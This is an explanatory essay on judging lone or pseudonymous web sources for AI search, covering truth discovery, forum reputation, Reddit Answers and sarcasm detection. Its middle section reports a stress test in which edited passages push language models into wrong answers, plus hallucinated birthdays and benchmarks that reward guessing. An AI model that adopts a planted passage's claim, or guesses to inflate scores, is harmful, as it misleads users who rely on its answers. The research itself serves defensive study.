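A new source starts at 0.60. One correct claim raises the estimate only to 0.67, and one false claim lowers it to 0.50. Twenty correct claims with no false ones raise it to 0.92. Starting from a prior avoids absurd weights, but the estimate for a new account then depends almost entirely on that prior. The 2014 paper argues that there is no good rule for choosing the number of imaginary claims, and that one number may not suit every source.

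Confidence-Aware Truth Discovery (CATD) accounts for how uncertain each estimate of a source's reliability is. It measures a source's error as a variance, the average squared distance between its claims and the current estimates of the truth. It then calculates a 95% confidence interval for that variance and bases the source's weight on the pessimistic upper end. In the CATD paper's example, two sources have a measured variance of 0.1, but the upper end is 0.12 for the source with 200 claims and 3.95 for the source with two. Using the upper end instead of the measured variance reduces the two-claim source's share of the total weight from 48% to 3%, slightly less than that of a source with 200 claims and 30 times the variance.

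CATD got 14.2% of the tested city populations wrong, compared with 15.7% for the best rival method and 52.6% for a majority vote. Its lead over the best rival was larger on corridor lengths measured by people's phones, where the error rates were 12.4% and 17.8%. These gains depend on competing claims, because every method returns the same answer when there is only one claim. The tested cities must therefore have had more competing claims than most cities in the dataset.

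CATD gives less weight to sources with few claims, but this has no effect on a single-source query, because the weight cancels out. When only one source answers a question, the estimated truth is that source's own claim, so its measured error is zero. These unchecked claims can inflate the source's weight on questions that other sources also answer. Suppose the source with two claims in the example makes 198 more on questions that nobody else answers. By the paper's formula, its weight rises about 3,200-fold, to 100 times that of the source with 200 checked claims of the same quality.

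Removing questions on which sources don't disagree before running the algorithm prevents this problem. One team found that doing so improved its results, according to the survey by Li and colleagues. But the system then has no estimate for the questions it removed.

CATD also assumes that no source makes errors on purpose, which is reasonable for a phone's motion sensor but rules out satire.

### A source that sometimes jokes

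Suppose a source answers a yes/no question. With probability s it is joking and asserts something false. Otherwise it is serious, and is right with probability r. If a claim is true, the source makes it only when serious and correct, which has probability (1 − s)r. If the claim is false, the source makes it either by honest mistake or as a joke, which has probability (1 − s)(1 − r) + s. The likelihood ratio, the factor by which the claim multiplies the odds that it is true, is

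(1 − s)r / ((1 − s)(1 − r) + s)

The table shows results for a source that is right 90% of the time when serious. The last column assumes both answers were equally likely beforehand.

| Share of jokes (s) | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 90% |
| 0.05 | 5.9 | 86% |
| 0.33 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.44 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 0.82 | 45% |

A joke share of just 5% cuts the ratio by a third. Above 44%, the claim counts as evidence against itself, so the source should have a negative weight. A negative weight still helps to settle a yes/no question, but it is much less useful on an open one. For example, ruling out glue leaves every other way of keeping cheese on a pizza.

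On open questions, a system that always gives the most probable answer can also repeat a claim that is probably false. Suppose there are ten equally likely false answers as well as the true one, and the source jokes half the time. Its claim has a 45% chance of being true. If the source's jokes and mistakes favour no particular false answer, each of the ten alternatives has a 5.5% chance. The claim is still the most probable single answer, so the system will repeat it.

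If a system could recognise every joke, it could discard the jokes from a source that jokes half the time, and the remaining posts would be as useful as any other source's, with a ratio of 9. When there are no other sources to compare, the system has to judge whether a post is a joke from its wording, its author's history or the type of question.

### Which pages end up alone

The type of question matters because some questions have a higher proportion of joke pages than others. The rates in the table below are invented and give the average number of pages of each type per question. If pages of each type appear independently, the chance that a retrieved page is a joke equals the joke rate divided by the total rate.

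| Type of question | Serious pages | Joke pages | Chance that a page is a joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well covered | 50 | 0.05 | 0.1% |
| Thinly covered | 0.1 | 0.05 | 33% |
| Absurd | 0.001 | 0.05 | 98% |
| An obscure person's birthday | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.1% |

Jokes are equally frequent in the first three rows. A lone page on a thinly covered question is a joke one time in three only because few serious writers cover such questions. Suppose a system applies the 0.1% joke rate from well-covered questions to that page. If the source is right 90% of the time when serious, the system would put the chance that the claim is true at 90%, when the real figure is 60%.

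The last row shows that scarcity alone isn't the problem. Few people have a motive to joke about a stranger's birthday, so the only page on it is probably sincere, though it may be mistaken. The risk is highest when a question attracts jokers or manipulators but gives serious authors no reason to write.

The same reasoning applies to propaganda. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots 13 questions based on false Russian claims, repeating them to get 416 answers. Only 34 answers cited the Pravda network, a group of websites linked to the Kremlin. Almost all of these answered narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories and had little mainstream coverage. This fits the selection effect. However, the researchers chose the questions because they already knew of related false claims, so the audit can't show how often a lone page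 on an ordinary obscure topic is false.

Searching for more information may make things worse in these cases. In *AI and the Search for Truth*, an interview published by the Siegel Family Endowment, the researcher Kylan Rutherford says his lab had earlier found that Google helped people assess misinformation when it returned reliable links, but could increase their belief in it when good pages were scarce.

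### What the model already knows

A language model's training also gives it some idea of how likely a claim is before it reads the page. Suppose the model starts with a 0.01% probability that glue is a sensible pizza ingredient. A page with a likelihood ratio of 5.9 raises this to about 0.06%, so the model should reject the advice even if it doesn't recognize the joke.

A model may have no reason to prefer any of 365 dates for an obscure person's birthday, in which case its answer depends entirely on the page it retrieves. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this weakness is predictable. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to answer only if it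 knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

A model's memory tends to be weakest on topics that few web pages cover. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) notes that models recall a fact more accurately when more training documents support it, and that retrieval systems also do worse on rare subjects. Memory can also mislead, since *RPDR* (2026) reports that models tend to confuse rare facts with more popular ones. And if the training data included the page that the search returns, the model's memory isn't independent evidence.

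A model that can answer a question correctly without documents may still switch to a wrong answer when a document supports it. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by taking questions that models had answered correctly and adding a passage edited to support a wrong answer. On one set of trivia questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 switched to the wrong answer 8% to 9% of the time when its instructions let it rely on its own knowledge. This rose to about 20% when it was instructed to treat the documents as the main source of truth, even if they seemed mistaken. Four models trained specifically to search switched 36% to 40% of the time on average, even under the looser instructions.

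Relying more on prior knowledge also causes errors, because a true report of something very unlikely, such as a recall of a food that has always been safe, looks just like a false one. A model that relies on prior knowledge enough to reject a single page's advice to use glue will also reject some accurate news until a second source confirms it.

### Reliability from other topics

When only one source answers a question, the system may still be able to check that source's answers to other questions. Most truth discovery methods already apply reliability estimates from one question to another, because they assume that a source is equally likely to be right about everything. Past answers are the most useful information available about a forum account that has given good plumbing advice for years and now answers a rare plumbing question.

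A source's track record is less useful when the subject changes. ResFrac's website is presumably a good source on how rock behaves under pressure, but that is little evidence that its reposted article on eating rocks is reliable. Systems can estimate reliability separately for each topic, but each estimate then rests on fewer claims, and shrinkage pulls it back towards the prior.

A source's record is also a poor guide to questions that only it covers, because a system can check claims only where other evidence exists, which usually means popular topics. *SmartMTD* (2017), another truth discovery paper, observes that sources face little penalty for false claims about less popular subjects. A website could earn an excellent record by being accurate on everything people check, yet be careless or facetious about the rest.

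### When to abstain

The remaining option is to decline to answer. Suppose a correct answer is worth g more to the user than silence, and a wrong answer costs h more than silence. If the answer has probability p of being right, answering is better when pg exceeds (1 − p)h, which means that

p > h/(g + h)

If an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. If it does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose using the same rule to grade language models. A test would state a threshold t, give one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know", and deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guessed would outscore an equally knowledgeable one that abstained.

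When the model has no useful prior information, a single page can't make a claim more probable than the page's own reliability. If a page is right 90% of the time when serious and has a 5% chance of being a joke, its answer has an 86% chance of being right. That is enough for a trivia question with a 50% threshold, but not for a food safety question with a 99% threshold. No single page of that quality could meet the higher threshold, even if it were certain to be serious. The system would also need strong prior information or a second independent source.

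Developers can train models to follow such thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a single model that learned to answer or abstain according to an accuracy target stated in the user's prompt. Someone still has to set the target, and Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to derive penalties from real harms, because those harms depend on the question, the application and the users.

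The rule also fails when the estimate of p is wrong. In the thinly covered example, a system that ignored the selection effect would estimate p at 90% and answer, because that exceeds the 75% threshold. With the correct figure of 60%, it would abstain.

Checking whether such estimates are accurate also takes more than one source. In an example by Hanada and Futami, one fallible reviewer judges whether a system's predictions came true. The same judgements could mean that the system's stated probabilities are off by an average of 12.5 percentage points or 15.6, depending on how often the reviewer is wrong. Developers therefore have to test a threshold on obscure questions whose answers they have established by other means.

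## What forum data show about authors who use pseudonyms

When a forum account is the only source for an answer, a system may still be able to examine the account's age, its past posts and how other users rated them. Human readers use similar evidence. According to *Identity and Deception in the Virtual Community*, a writer's history of accurate posts is important to whether readers believe an article, as is any sign that the writer stands to gain from it.

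### Scoring the members of a health forum

Mukherjee, Weikum and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2014), in *People on Drugs*, tried to score pseudonymous authors and their claims together. They collected 2.8 million posts by 15,000 members of the health forum healthboards.com and used a program to extract claims about drug side effects. Their model estimated whether each claim was true, whether each post was objective and whether each user was trustworthy.

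The model relies on the same circular principle as truth discovery, but it also uses the wording of posts and learns from claims that experts have already settled. For these, the team used the Mayo Clinic's website, which lists each drug's common, less common and rare side effects.

Whenever a user makes a claim in a post, the model links the user, the post and the claim in a triangle. Each triangle has a set of features f, and the probability of a set of verdicts S on the claims is

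Pr(S | posts, users) = (1/Z) ∏ exp(Σ wf)

The product runs over all triangles, w is the weight of each feature, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Some features count particular kinds of words in the post, such as "might", "if", "therefore" and terms for emotions. Others describe the user, including age, gender, typical post length, thanks received from other members, and how many questions and replies they have posted.

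The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Set each user's trustworthiness to the share of that user's claims that the last round judged true.
2. Use these scores and the current feature weights to judge the claims without expert labels again.
3. Adjust the feature weights to fit the verdicts.

The expert labels stay fixed throughout, which makes it harder for users who repeat one another's mistakes to raise one another's scores.

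The team tested the model on six families of drugs, training it on 80% of the data and testing it on the rest. The table shows the average accuracy across the six families.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Counting how often users report a side effect | 57.6% |
| Standard classifier, one record per side effect | 69.0% |
| Standard classifier, one record per mention | 78.1% |
| Full model | 82.2% |

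The classifiers used the same features and expert labels as the full model, so most of the improvement over counting came from the features and labels. Linking users, posts and claims added about four percentage points. Emotion words were the most informative features, followed by post length.

This test counted only common side effects as true, so a patient who correctly reported a rare one was marked as wrong. In a second test, which also accepted less common side effects, accuracy ranged from 75% to 86%. The model classified between 61% and 99% of the rare side effects as true, depending on the drug, although its training data had not labelled them as true.

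The results may not apply to accounts with short histories. The team chose users by how often they posted, and about 90% of them had more than 40 posts. The trust score also has no shrinkage to correct for small samples.

Judging reliability by wording can also mislead. Mukherjee and colleagues give the example of a patient who took Xanax with two other drugs and described dreams of being thrown around the bed, adding "I know this sounds crazy". They consider the style a reason to doubt that Xanax causes hallucinations. But a patient who really had a frightening reaction may well write in the same style. A deadpan joke such as the glue comment could look more objective than the patient's post because it gives an exact quantity in a calm tone.

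The model is now mainly of historical interest, since it relies on fixed word lists that predate modern language models. *Probabilistic Graphical Models for Credibility Analysis in Evolving Online Communities* (2017) continued the work with data from the same forum. More recent studies of Reddit use better tools, but they examine what voters reward and what AI search selects, and don't test whether users' claims are true.

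### What votes measure

Forum members vote for many reasons, and Mukherjee and colleagues point out that a user can be thanked for compassion and still give incorrect information. They asked two judges which users they would follow for advice on a drug, then compared the answers with rankings of users by the model's trust scores and by number of thanks. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the trust ranking scored 1 for Xanax and 0.81 for a thyroid drug, while the thanks ranking scored 0.82 and 0.57.

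Early votes also influence later ones. In 2013 Muchnik, Aral and Taylor published an experiment on an unnamed news site. MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* reports that they randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. Each manipulation was a single vote up or down, as Aral explains in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Problem With Online Ratings*. Because they assigned these votes at random, differences in comment quality couldn't explain the effects. An extra upvote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias*. Users tended to correct the artificial downvotes.

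Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, got different results on Reddit from those of the 2013 experiment. An extra upvote raised the final scores of posts by 11% but didn't significantly raise the average score of comments. An extra downvote lowered the scores of comments by 37%. The results may differ because Reddit ranks comments by score, so an early downvote makes a comment less visible to later voters, while the site in the 2013 experiment ordered comments only by time. In both experiments, one arbitrary vote could change the final score, so scores partly reflect luck.

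Many popular comments are also humorous. In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) asked a language model what made each of 16,000 comments worth an upvote. All the comments had scored in the top 5% of their communities. The model labelled 51% of those from 2016 and 34% of those from 2022 as humorous. In the 2022 sample, humour was among the values of all 80 communities except r/legaladvice, while accuracy appeared in no more than 60. Human checkers agreed with 77% of the model's labels. The researchers didn't label low-scoring comments in the same way, so the figures don't show whether joking raises a comment's score.

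An example with invented numbers shows how votes for jokes can make scores a less reliable guide to correctness. Suppose 60% of the replies in a thread are correct, 25% are honest mistakes and 15% are jokes. If 10% of the correct replies get a high score, compared with 5% of the mistakes and 5% of the jokes, then 75% of high-scoring replies are correct. If voters enjoy the jokes and give 15% of them a high score, only 63% of high-scoring replies are correct, which is little better than the 60% expected from choosing a reply at random.

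*The Language of Approval* (2025) finds that Reddit communities reward clear reasoning "with minimal hedging", so voters may give an author who admits doubts a lower score than an equally well-informed author who sounds sure.

A site can reduce the confusion by asking voters for their reasons. On the technology site Slashdot, moderators choose a label such as "Informative" or "Funny". In 2003 Slashdot told users that "Funny" ratings didn't improve their karma, a measure of an author's standing. Later guidance lists funny comments among those that improve karma. Under either policy, the label on a comment would help an assistant recognise a joke, which a single total of upvotes can't do.

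A low score is also weak evidence against a comment. In *Slash(dot) and Burn*, Lampe and Resnick (2004) found that only 28% of 489,948 Slashdot comments had received any rating. Moderators rated 59% of the earliest fifth of comments in a discussion but only 7% of the last fifth. Other users who reviewed the ratings considered 92% of them fair, but moderators reversed fewer than half of the unfair ones.

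### What Reddit's AI search selects

In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) audited Reddit Answers, an AI feature that searches Reddit and writes an answer from what it finds, to study how it chooses among comments. They turned posts from 20 advice and support communities into 10,000 short questions and submitted each one three times. They collected the threads behind the answers, which contained 14.68 million comments. They compared the comments the system used with others in the same thread, so differences between topics or communities couldn't explain the results.

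The system strongly favoured comments that were already prominent. The median selected comment was at the 91st percentile for score within its thread, and the median unselected comment was at the 45th. Selected comments typically appeared 1.2 hours after the original post, while the others typically appeared after 5.9 hours. Only 0.5% of selected comments scored zero or below, compared with 5.1% of all comments.

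The odds of selection also varied with style. They were 49% higher with an increase of one standard deviation in formality, and 21% lower with the same increase in experiential language, such as first-person words, the past tense and words for feelings. Voters had similar preferences, which explains part of the pattern. Among comments of similar score, age and position in the thread, the same increases went with 21% higher odds for formality and 14% lower odds for experiential language.

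An author's karma, a Reddit score that reflects past votes, had no significant overall association with whether Reddit's assistant selected their comments. Reddit has far more information about its accounts than an outside search engine does, but there was little sign that its assistant favoured authors with good records, apart from the visibility their comments already had.

Goyal and colleagues didn't check whether the comments were true or serious. They also couldn't change a comment's style while keeping everything else the same, so the associations may not be causal. Formal comments may be chosen partly because they answer the question more directly, though the main findings held up in tests of how much such hidden differences could matter. Preferring high-scoring comments would have helped with the pizza question, where the top comment was right, but preferring formal instructions could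 favour a joke written as a recipe.

The system also removes signs of personal experience when it writes the answer. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the words in the quoted comments but 0.06% of those in the answers. A commenter's account of their own experience becomes general advice, and a reader can no longer tell whether it came from one person or many.

These findings may not apply to other assistants. The team also put 1,000 of the questions to two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, and only 18 of their 4,932 citations were to Reddit.

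### Why new names limit reputation

An account's history is less useful if its owner can abandon it. Someone who has ruined the reputation of one account can open another, so readers have reason to distrust new accounts, including those of honest newcomers. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (1999; journal version 2001), Friedman and Resnick used game theory to study whether a community could avoid this distrust.

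In their model, players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheaters get nothing. If one player cheats and the other cooperates, the cheater gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. In each round, a fraction α of the players leave and the same number of newcomers arrive. Everyone can see the full history of each name.

If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous round, so nobody gains by cheating. But a player who can change names freely can cheat and then be welcomed back as a newcomer. The community could threaten to stop all cooperation after any offence, but then one malicious player or one accident would end cooperation for everyone.

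The stable solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues". They cooperate with established players, who sometimes cheat them in return. This makes a good old name worth more than a new one. In a large population with very few accidents, established players must cheat newcomers with probability

q = 1/((1 − α)(2 − α))

and the average score per round falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α). If 10% of players leave each round, q is 58% and the community loses about 5% of the benefits of cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does substantially better, provided that the population is large, turnover is below 30% and there is a small but steady rate of accidents. Established players need a large enough advantage over newcomers to deter them from cheating and starting again, and the least wasteful way to create it is to transfer points from newcomers to them.

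The same incentive limits any system that scores forum accounts. With the earlier shrinkage formula, one false claim lowers a new account's estimated reliability from 0.60 to 0.50, but its owner can get back to 0.60 by registering again. A bad record therefore lowers the scores only of people who keep their names, and the starting estimate has to allow for people who change them. The game doesn't describe people who post jokes and don't care whether anyone trusts their account.

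Distrust harms honest people. Friedman and Resnick cite a news report about a girl who spent months in an online support group for parents of premature babies, pretending to have a similar problem. After the deception came out, members of the group, which had about 400 people, agreed to give a coordinator information confirming that they were parents of premature babies. Many stopped posting, and the suspicion put off some newcomers. Distrust is especially hard on someone who opens an account to report one sensitive experience, because that person may never post enough to earn trust.

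An entry fee would discourage people from changing names, but a fee high enough to deter the rich would exclude the poor. Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person one permanent pseudonym per community. An intermediary would check the person's identity and then certify a pseudonym cryptographically, without learning what it was. Ford and Strauss also argue that disposable identities are the main problem, not anonymity itself. They propose "pseudonym parties", where people would appear in person to get one online identity each. Either scheme would preserve a joker's record, but a reader would still have to work out which posts were jokes.

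### Whether to believe an unknown speaker

Philosophers disagree about how much accountability testimony needs. In *Anonymous Assertions*, Goldberg (2013) argues that speakers and hearers may reasonably expect less of each other when there are few ways to hold speakers responsible. An anonymous assertion therefore doesn't carry the usual promise that the speaker is in a position to know. On this view, people can learn from ordinary assertions partly because speakers make them publicly. A long-standing pseudonym is an intermediate case, since its owner can lose the account's reputation but may face no consequences offline.

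In *Trustworthiness and truth*, Frost-Arnold (2014) argues that making people accountable can hinder both the spread of true beliefs and the detection of errors. Some people will share what they know only if nobody can identify them. Slashdot gave this as its reason for allowing anonymous posts, and Friedman and Resnick say that support forums for diseases such as AIDS couldn't function without some guarantee of anonymity.

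These arguments are compatible because Goldberg asks how much an anonymous claim should count once someone has made it, while Frost-Arnold asks which rules help people form true beliefs. A real-name rule might raise the average reliability of posts but reduce coverage of subjects that people find embarrassing or dangerous to discuss. The right choice depends on the subject, since people have little reason to hide their identity when giving advice about pizza but may have good reason to when describing a reaction to a psychiatric drug.

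The health forum provides some evidence that pseudonymous reports can add useful information. Mukherjee and colleagues looked for side effects that forum members had reported but the Mayo Clinic hadn't listed for that drug. For Xanax and the thyroid drug, they took the ten side effects their model rated most credible and ten chosen at random. Two experts then read the discussions and judged which reports were credible. The model's ranking got a perfect score for both drugs, while ranking by number of reports scored 0.31 for Xanax and 0.94 for the thyroid drug. However, the experts agreed only moderately. They also judged the reports by reading the forum, so the test doesn't show that the drugs caused the symptoms.

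Ajiboro (2023) argues in *Anonymous testimony and epistemic responsibility* that when the speaker is unknown, the hearer is responsible for forming a sound belief. An assistant makes this harder if it turns one person's experience into general advice. It could instead say that one forum member, whose account is three years old, reported hallucinations while taking Xanax with two other drugs. That would describe the evidence accurately even if Xanax didn't cause the hallucinations.

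## How well sarcasm can be detected from text

A sarcasm detector tries to judge whether a particular post is a joke, which an account's record can't settle. As Jang and Frassinelli (2024) note in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, published scores for detectors range from 0.51 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Part of that spread comes from differences in the test data, especially in who decided which remarks were sarcastic.

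### Who decides what counts as sarcasm

Some Reddit users end sarcastic comments with the tag "/s". Khodak, Saunshi and Vodrahalli (2017), in *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm*, used these tags to build SARC, a collection of 533 million comments from 2009 to 2017, about 1.3 million of them tagged. They counted a tag only at the end of a comment and included only commenters who had already used it. They also left out replies to sarcastic comments, because people often answer sarcasm with untagged sarcasm.

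Sarcasm tags are rarely wrong, but many sarcastic comments don't have one. Khodak and colleagues checked 500 tagged and 500 untagged comments by hand and found that 1% of the tags were mistakes and 2% of the untagged comments were clearly sarcastic. Only 0.25% of the corpus is tagged, so this suggests about eight untagged sarcastic comments for every tagged one, though the 2% is based on only ten comments.

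Authors leave the tag out when they don't know about it or think the joke is obvious. *Representing Social Media Users for Sarcasm Detection* (2018) points out that the tagged examples are therefore the ones their authors considered ambiguous. The glue comment had no tag. A detector that uses SARC is trained on few jokes of that kind labelled as jokes, and possibly on some labelled as serious.

Other datasets rely on outside readers, who can't know what the author intended. For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three serious tweets they had posted. Each user also explained the sarcastic tweet and rewrote it in literal terms. Oprea and Magdy then compared the users' own labels with the majority judgment of three outside readers for each tweet in the test portion.

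| | Readers said sarcastic | Readers said serious |
|---|---|---|
| Author meant it sarcastically | 61 | 26 |
| Author meant it seriously | 50 | 322 |

The readers missed 30% of the intended sarcasm, and 45% of the tweets they called sarcastic were serious. They also disagreed with one another, scoring between 0.36 and 0.39 on the kappa scale of agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

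People did better on SARC. Khodak and colleagues showed five people pairs of replies to the same comment, along with the whole thread. One reply in each pair had been tagged as sarcastic, but the tag was removed. On average, the five people picked the sarcastic reply 82% of the time, and their majority vote was right 92% of the time. But they knew that exactly one reply in each pair was sarcastic, and an assistant reading a web page doesn't have that information.

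An assistant needs to identify what the author intended, because that determines whether the author is asserting the claim at all. Most detectors are not trained on data that records this intention. Oprea and Magdy tested several on the tweets they collected, using the F-score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are sarcastic) with recall (the share of sarcastic items that are flagged). The best detector scored 0.364, compared with 0.616 for human readers. The same design had scored 0.874 on tweets that earlier researchers had labelled by hashtags such as #sarcasm.

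### How detectors work

The simplest detectors count words. In the SARC dataset, "obviously", "clearly" and "totally" were among the strongest signs of sarcasm, and a classifier based on single words and word pairs chose the right reply 76% of the time. These words help detect overt sarcasm, but not a deadpan recipe for pizza with glue, which contains none of them.

Later designs look for incongruity, such as a positive verb attached to an unpleasant situation. More recent ones take a language model already trained on general text and fine-tune it, or train it further, on labelled examples. In *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance*, Gole and Miranskyy (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-13b on political comments from SARC, half of them sarcastic. The fine-tuned model reached 83% accuracy, about the same as the average person. GPT-4 reached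 70% without fine-tuning.

Developers can also ask a general-purpose model whether a passage is sarcastic. *SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven prompted models with fine-tuned ones on six datasets. The fine-tuned models did better overall, although GPT-4 Turbo scored higher on some datasets. On arguments from an online debate forum, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.80 after seeing two worked examples, and RoBERTa, a fine-tuned model, scored 0.70. On tweets labelled by their own authors, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.52 and RoBERTa 0.64.

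GPT-4 Turbo scored low on those tweets because it flagged too many serious ones as sarcastic. Its published percentages correspond to a test set of 299 tweets, 38 of them sarcastic. It flagged 92 tweets, of which 34 were sarcastic and 58 were serious. *Focus on What You Need* (2026) reports the same tendency for posts that combine text and images. GPT-4V found 97% of the sarcastic posts, but only 59% of the posts it flagged were sarcastic.

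*Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a harder task, sorting lines from television comedies into seven types of sarcasm or "not sarcasm". Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy, 57%, when it reasoned step by step. About half the lines were not sarcastic, so always answering "not sarcasm" would have scored about 50%. On a measure that gives each category equal weight, the best model, Gemini 2.5, scored 0.37, compared with 0.67 for a trained human annotator.

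Their results for Claude also show a trade-off. With step-by-step reasoning, Claude correctly identified 33% of deadpan lines and 91% of serious ones. When prompted to compare the emotion of a line with that of its setting, it identified 50% of deadpan lines, close to the human 55%, but its accuracy on serious lines fell to 66%.

### Breaking the judgement into steps

Step-by-step reasoning doesn't always help models detect sarcasm. *Is Sarcasm Detection a Step-by-Step Reasoning Process in Large Language Models?* notes that people seem to grasp sarcasm intuitively and all at once. The paper introduces several prompts to test this, including a "chain of contradiction" that compares what a remark appears to mean with what its author probably intends.

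Inoshita and Mizuno (2025), in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, divided the work among separate calls to a language model:

1. One call scores the literal meaning of the text from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive).
2. Another invents a plausible situation in which someone might have written it.
3. A third scores how people would normally regard that situation, on the same scale.
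4. Ordinary arithmetic gives the difference between the two scores and checks whether one is positive and the other negative.
5. Another call estimates how well the text fits a sarcastic intention.
6. A simple statistical formula, fitted to labelled examples, turns these numbers into a probability of sarcasm.

Suppose the glue comment gets 0.5 for its literal meaning, because it recommends something, and −0.9 for how people normally regard glue in food. The difference of 1.4 suggests sarcasm. But sincere but dangerous advice would produce the same difference, so the method depends heavily on its estimate of the writer's intention. Accuracy fell most when Inoshita and Mizuno removed that estimate.

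They compared methods on two collections of forum debates and one of tweets:

| Method | Average accuracy | Seconds per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 71.8% | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini, asked directly | 73.1% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, chain of contradiction | 71.8% | 0.8 |
| CAF-I, several agents checking one another | 66.5% | 21.1 |
| World-model method | 75.0% | 7.7 |

The new method scored two percentage points higher than asking the model directly, but took more than eight times as long. That gain doesn't justify the extra time for an assistant that has to check many passages before it answers. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with the larger GPT-4.1 raised the average by only 0.1 points.

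### Unfamiliar text and newer models

A sarcasm detector that does well on one dataset may do badly on another. Jang and Frassinelli fine-tuned three models on four datasets and tested each on the others. RoBERTa scored 0.80 on held-out posts from the debate forums it had trained on, but between 0.39 and 0.54 on television dialogue, tweets and simulated conversations. It had learned from the debate posts to associate sarcasm with anger and swearing, which are less useful for spotting friendly mockery. Training on all the datasets together didn't solve the problem.

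Detectors can also learn accidental features of a dataset. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) gives an extreme example from fake news detection in Urdu, where the fake articles in one collection were 3.4 times as long as the real ones. A model trained on that collection labelled 99.7% of another as fake, though the second was split evenly between real and fake articles. The debate-forum dataset that RoBERTa did well on has a milder imbalance, with sarcastic posts averaging 42 words and serious ones 56.

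Most of these scores come from models that their developers have since replaced, and there is little evidence on newer ones. In July 2026, Mahato, Mishra and Ghosh reported in *LLMs in Sarcasm Detection?* that models with near-perfect accuracy on machine-written sarcasm did no better than chance on real human speech. They attribute this to the models recognising statistical traces of generated text. *Small Wins Big* (2026) found that a small fine-tuned model beat prompted Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 3 and Phi-4 at detecting sarcasm in text that mixes Hindi and English.

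The industry analyst AIMultiple tested more recent systems, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on several tasks that included irony. GPT 5.5 scored at least 73% on every task. That is not much better than the older results, but the figures are hard to compare because the test data differ.

### What context adds

People often need context beyond the text to tell whether a comment is ironic. In *Humans Require Context to Infer Ironic Intent*, Wallace, Choe and colleagues (2014) had three students label 3,020 Reddit comments. The students could ask to see the thread, the page under discussion and the commenter's earlier comments. On average, they asked for this context on 30% of the comments, and more often on those that at least one of them later labeled ironic. A classifier based on word counts tended to make mistakes on the same comments for which students asked for context.

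One of these comments began "Great idea on the talkathon Cruz" and appeared in a forum for American conservatives. The text didn't show whether the praise for Ted Cruz, a conservative senator, was sincere, though the forum suggested it was. But the author had repeatedly mocked Cruz in earlier comments, and after reading those, all three students decided the praise was ironic.

A forum's customs still help in detecting sarcasm, because they indicate how common it is there. Khodak and colleagues found less sarcasm in well-moderated and specialist communities, such as the science community, than in controversial and loosely moderated ones.

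So far, context has helped detectors less than it helps people. In Jang and Frassinelli's tests, adding the preceding situation or dialogue raised scores by only 0.01 to 0.03. But they just joined the context to the remark and didn't test author histories, so better methods may gain more.

*The Iron(ic) Melting Pot* (2023) points out that readers can understand an ironic remark only if they know the truth, or the accepted view, about its subject. Irony is therefore hardest to recognise on obscure subjects, where a model's knowledge is weakest.

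A retrieved snippet may not include its thread, forum or author, in which case the detector has to guess the context from the passage, as the world-model method does. The snippet may also leave out the author's own sarcasm label, because "/s" comes at the end of a comment and the snippet may stop before it. Developers could avoid some of this loss of context by running the detector on the whole thread in advance and storing the result with each passage.

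### Satirical news

Labels for satire are easier to get because they can come from the publisher. One common dataset labels headlines from The Onion as satire and headlines from HuffPost as serious. *Semantic Web and Creative AI* (2025), a report on work from 2023, describes a test of ChatGPT on 100 of these headlines. ChatGPT classified 71 correctly, but it recognised only 28 of the 50 Onion headlines and mistook seven serious ones for satire. A classifier trained on the full dataset had reached 90%.

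That classifier may have partly learned to tell two publishers apart by their house styles. If the publisher is known, a list of satirical websites works better. The list fails when another site reposts the article, as ResFrac did with the advice to eat rocks, so the system must then detect the satire from the text.

### When sarcasm is rare

Sarcasm is rarer in ordinary text than in the many benchmarks that contain equal numbers of sarcastic and serious passages. *Generating Faithful Synthetic Data with Large Language Models* (2023) puts sarcasm at under 1% of social media text. Jang and Frassinelli cite rates of 8% to 12% from studies of conversation and online debate. The rate matters because even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when sarcasm is rare.

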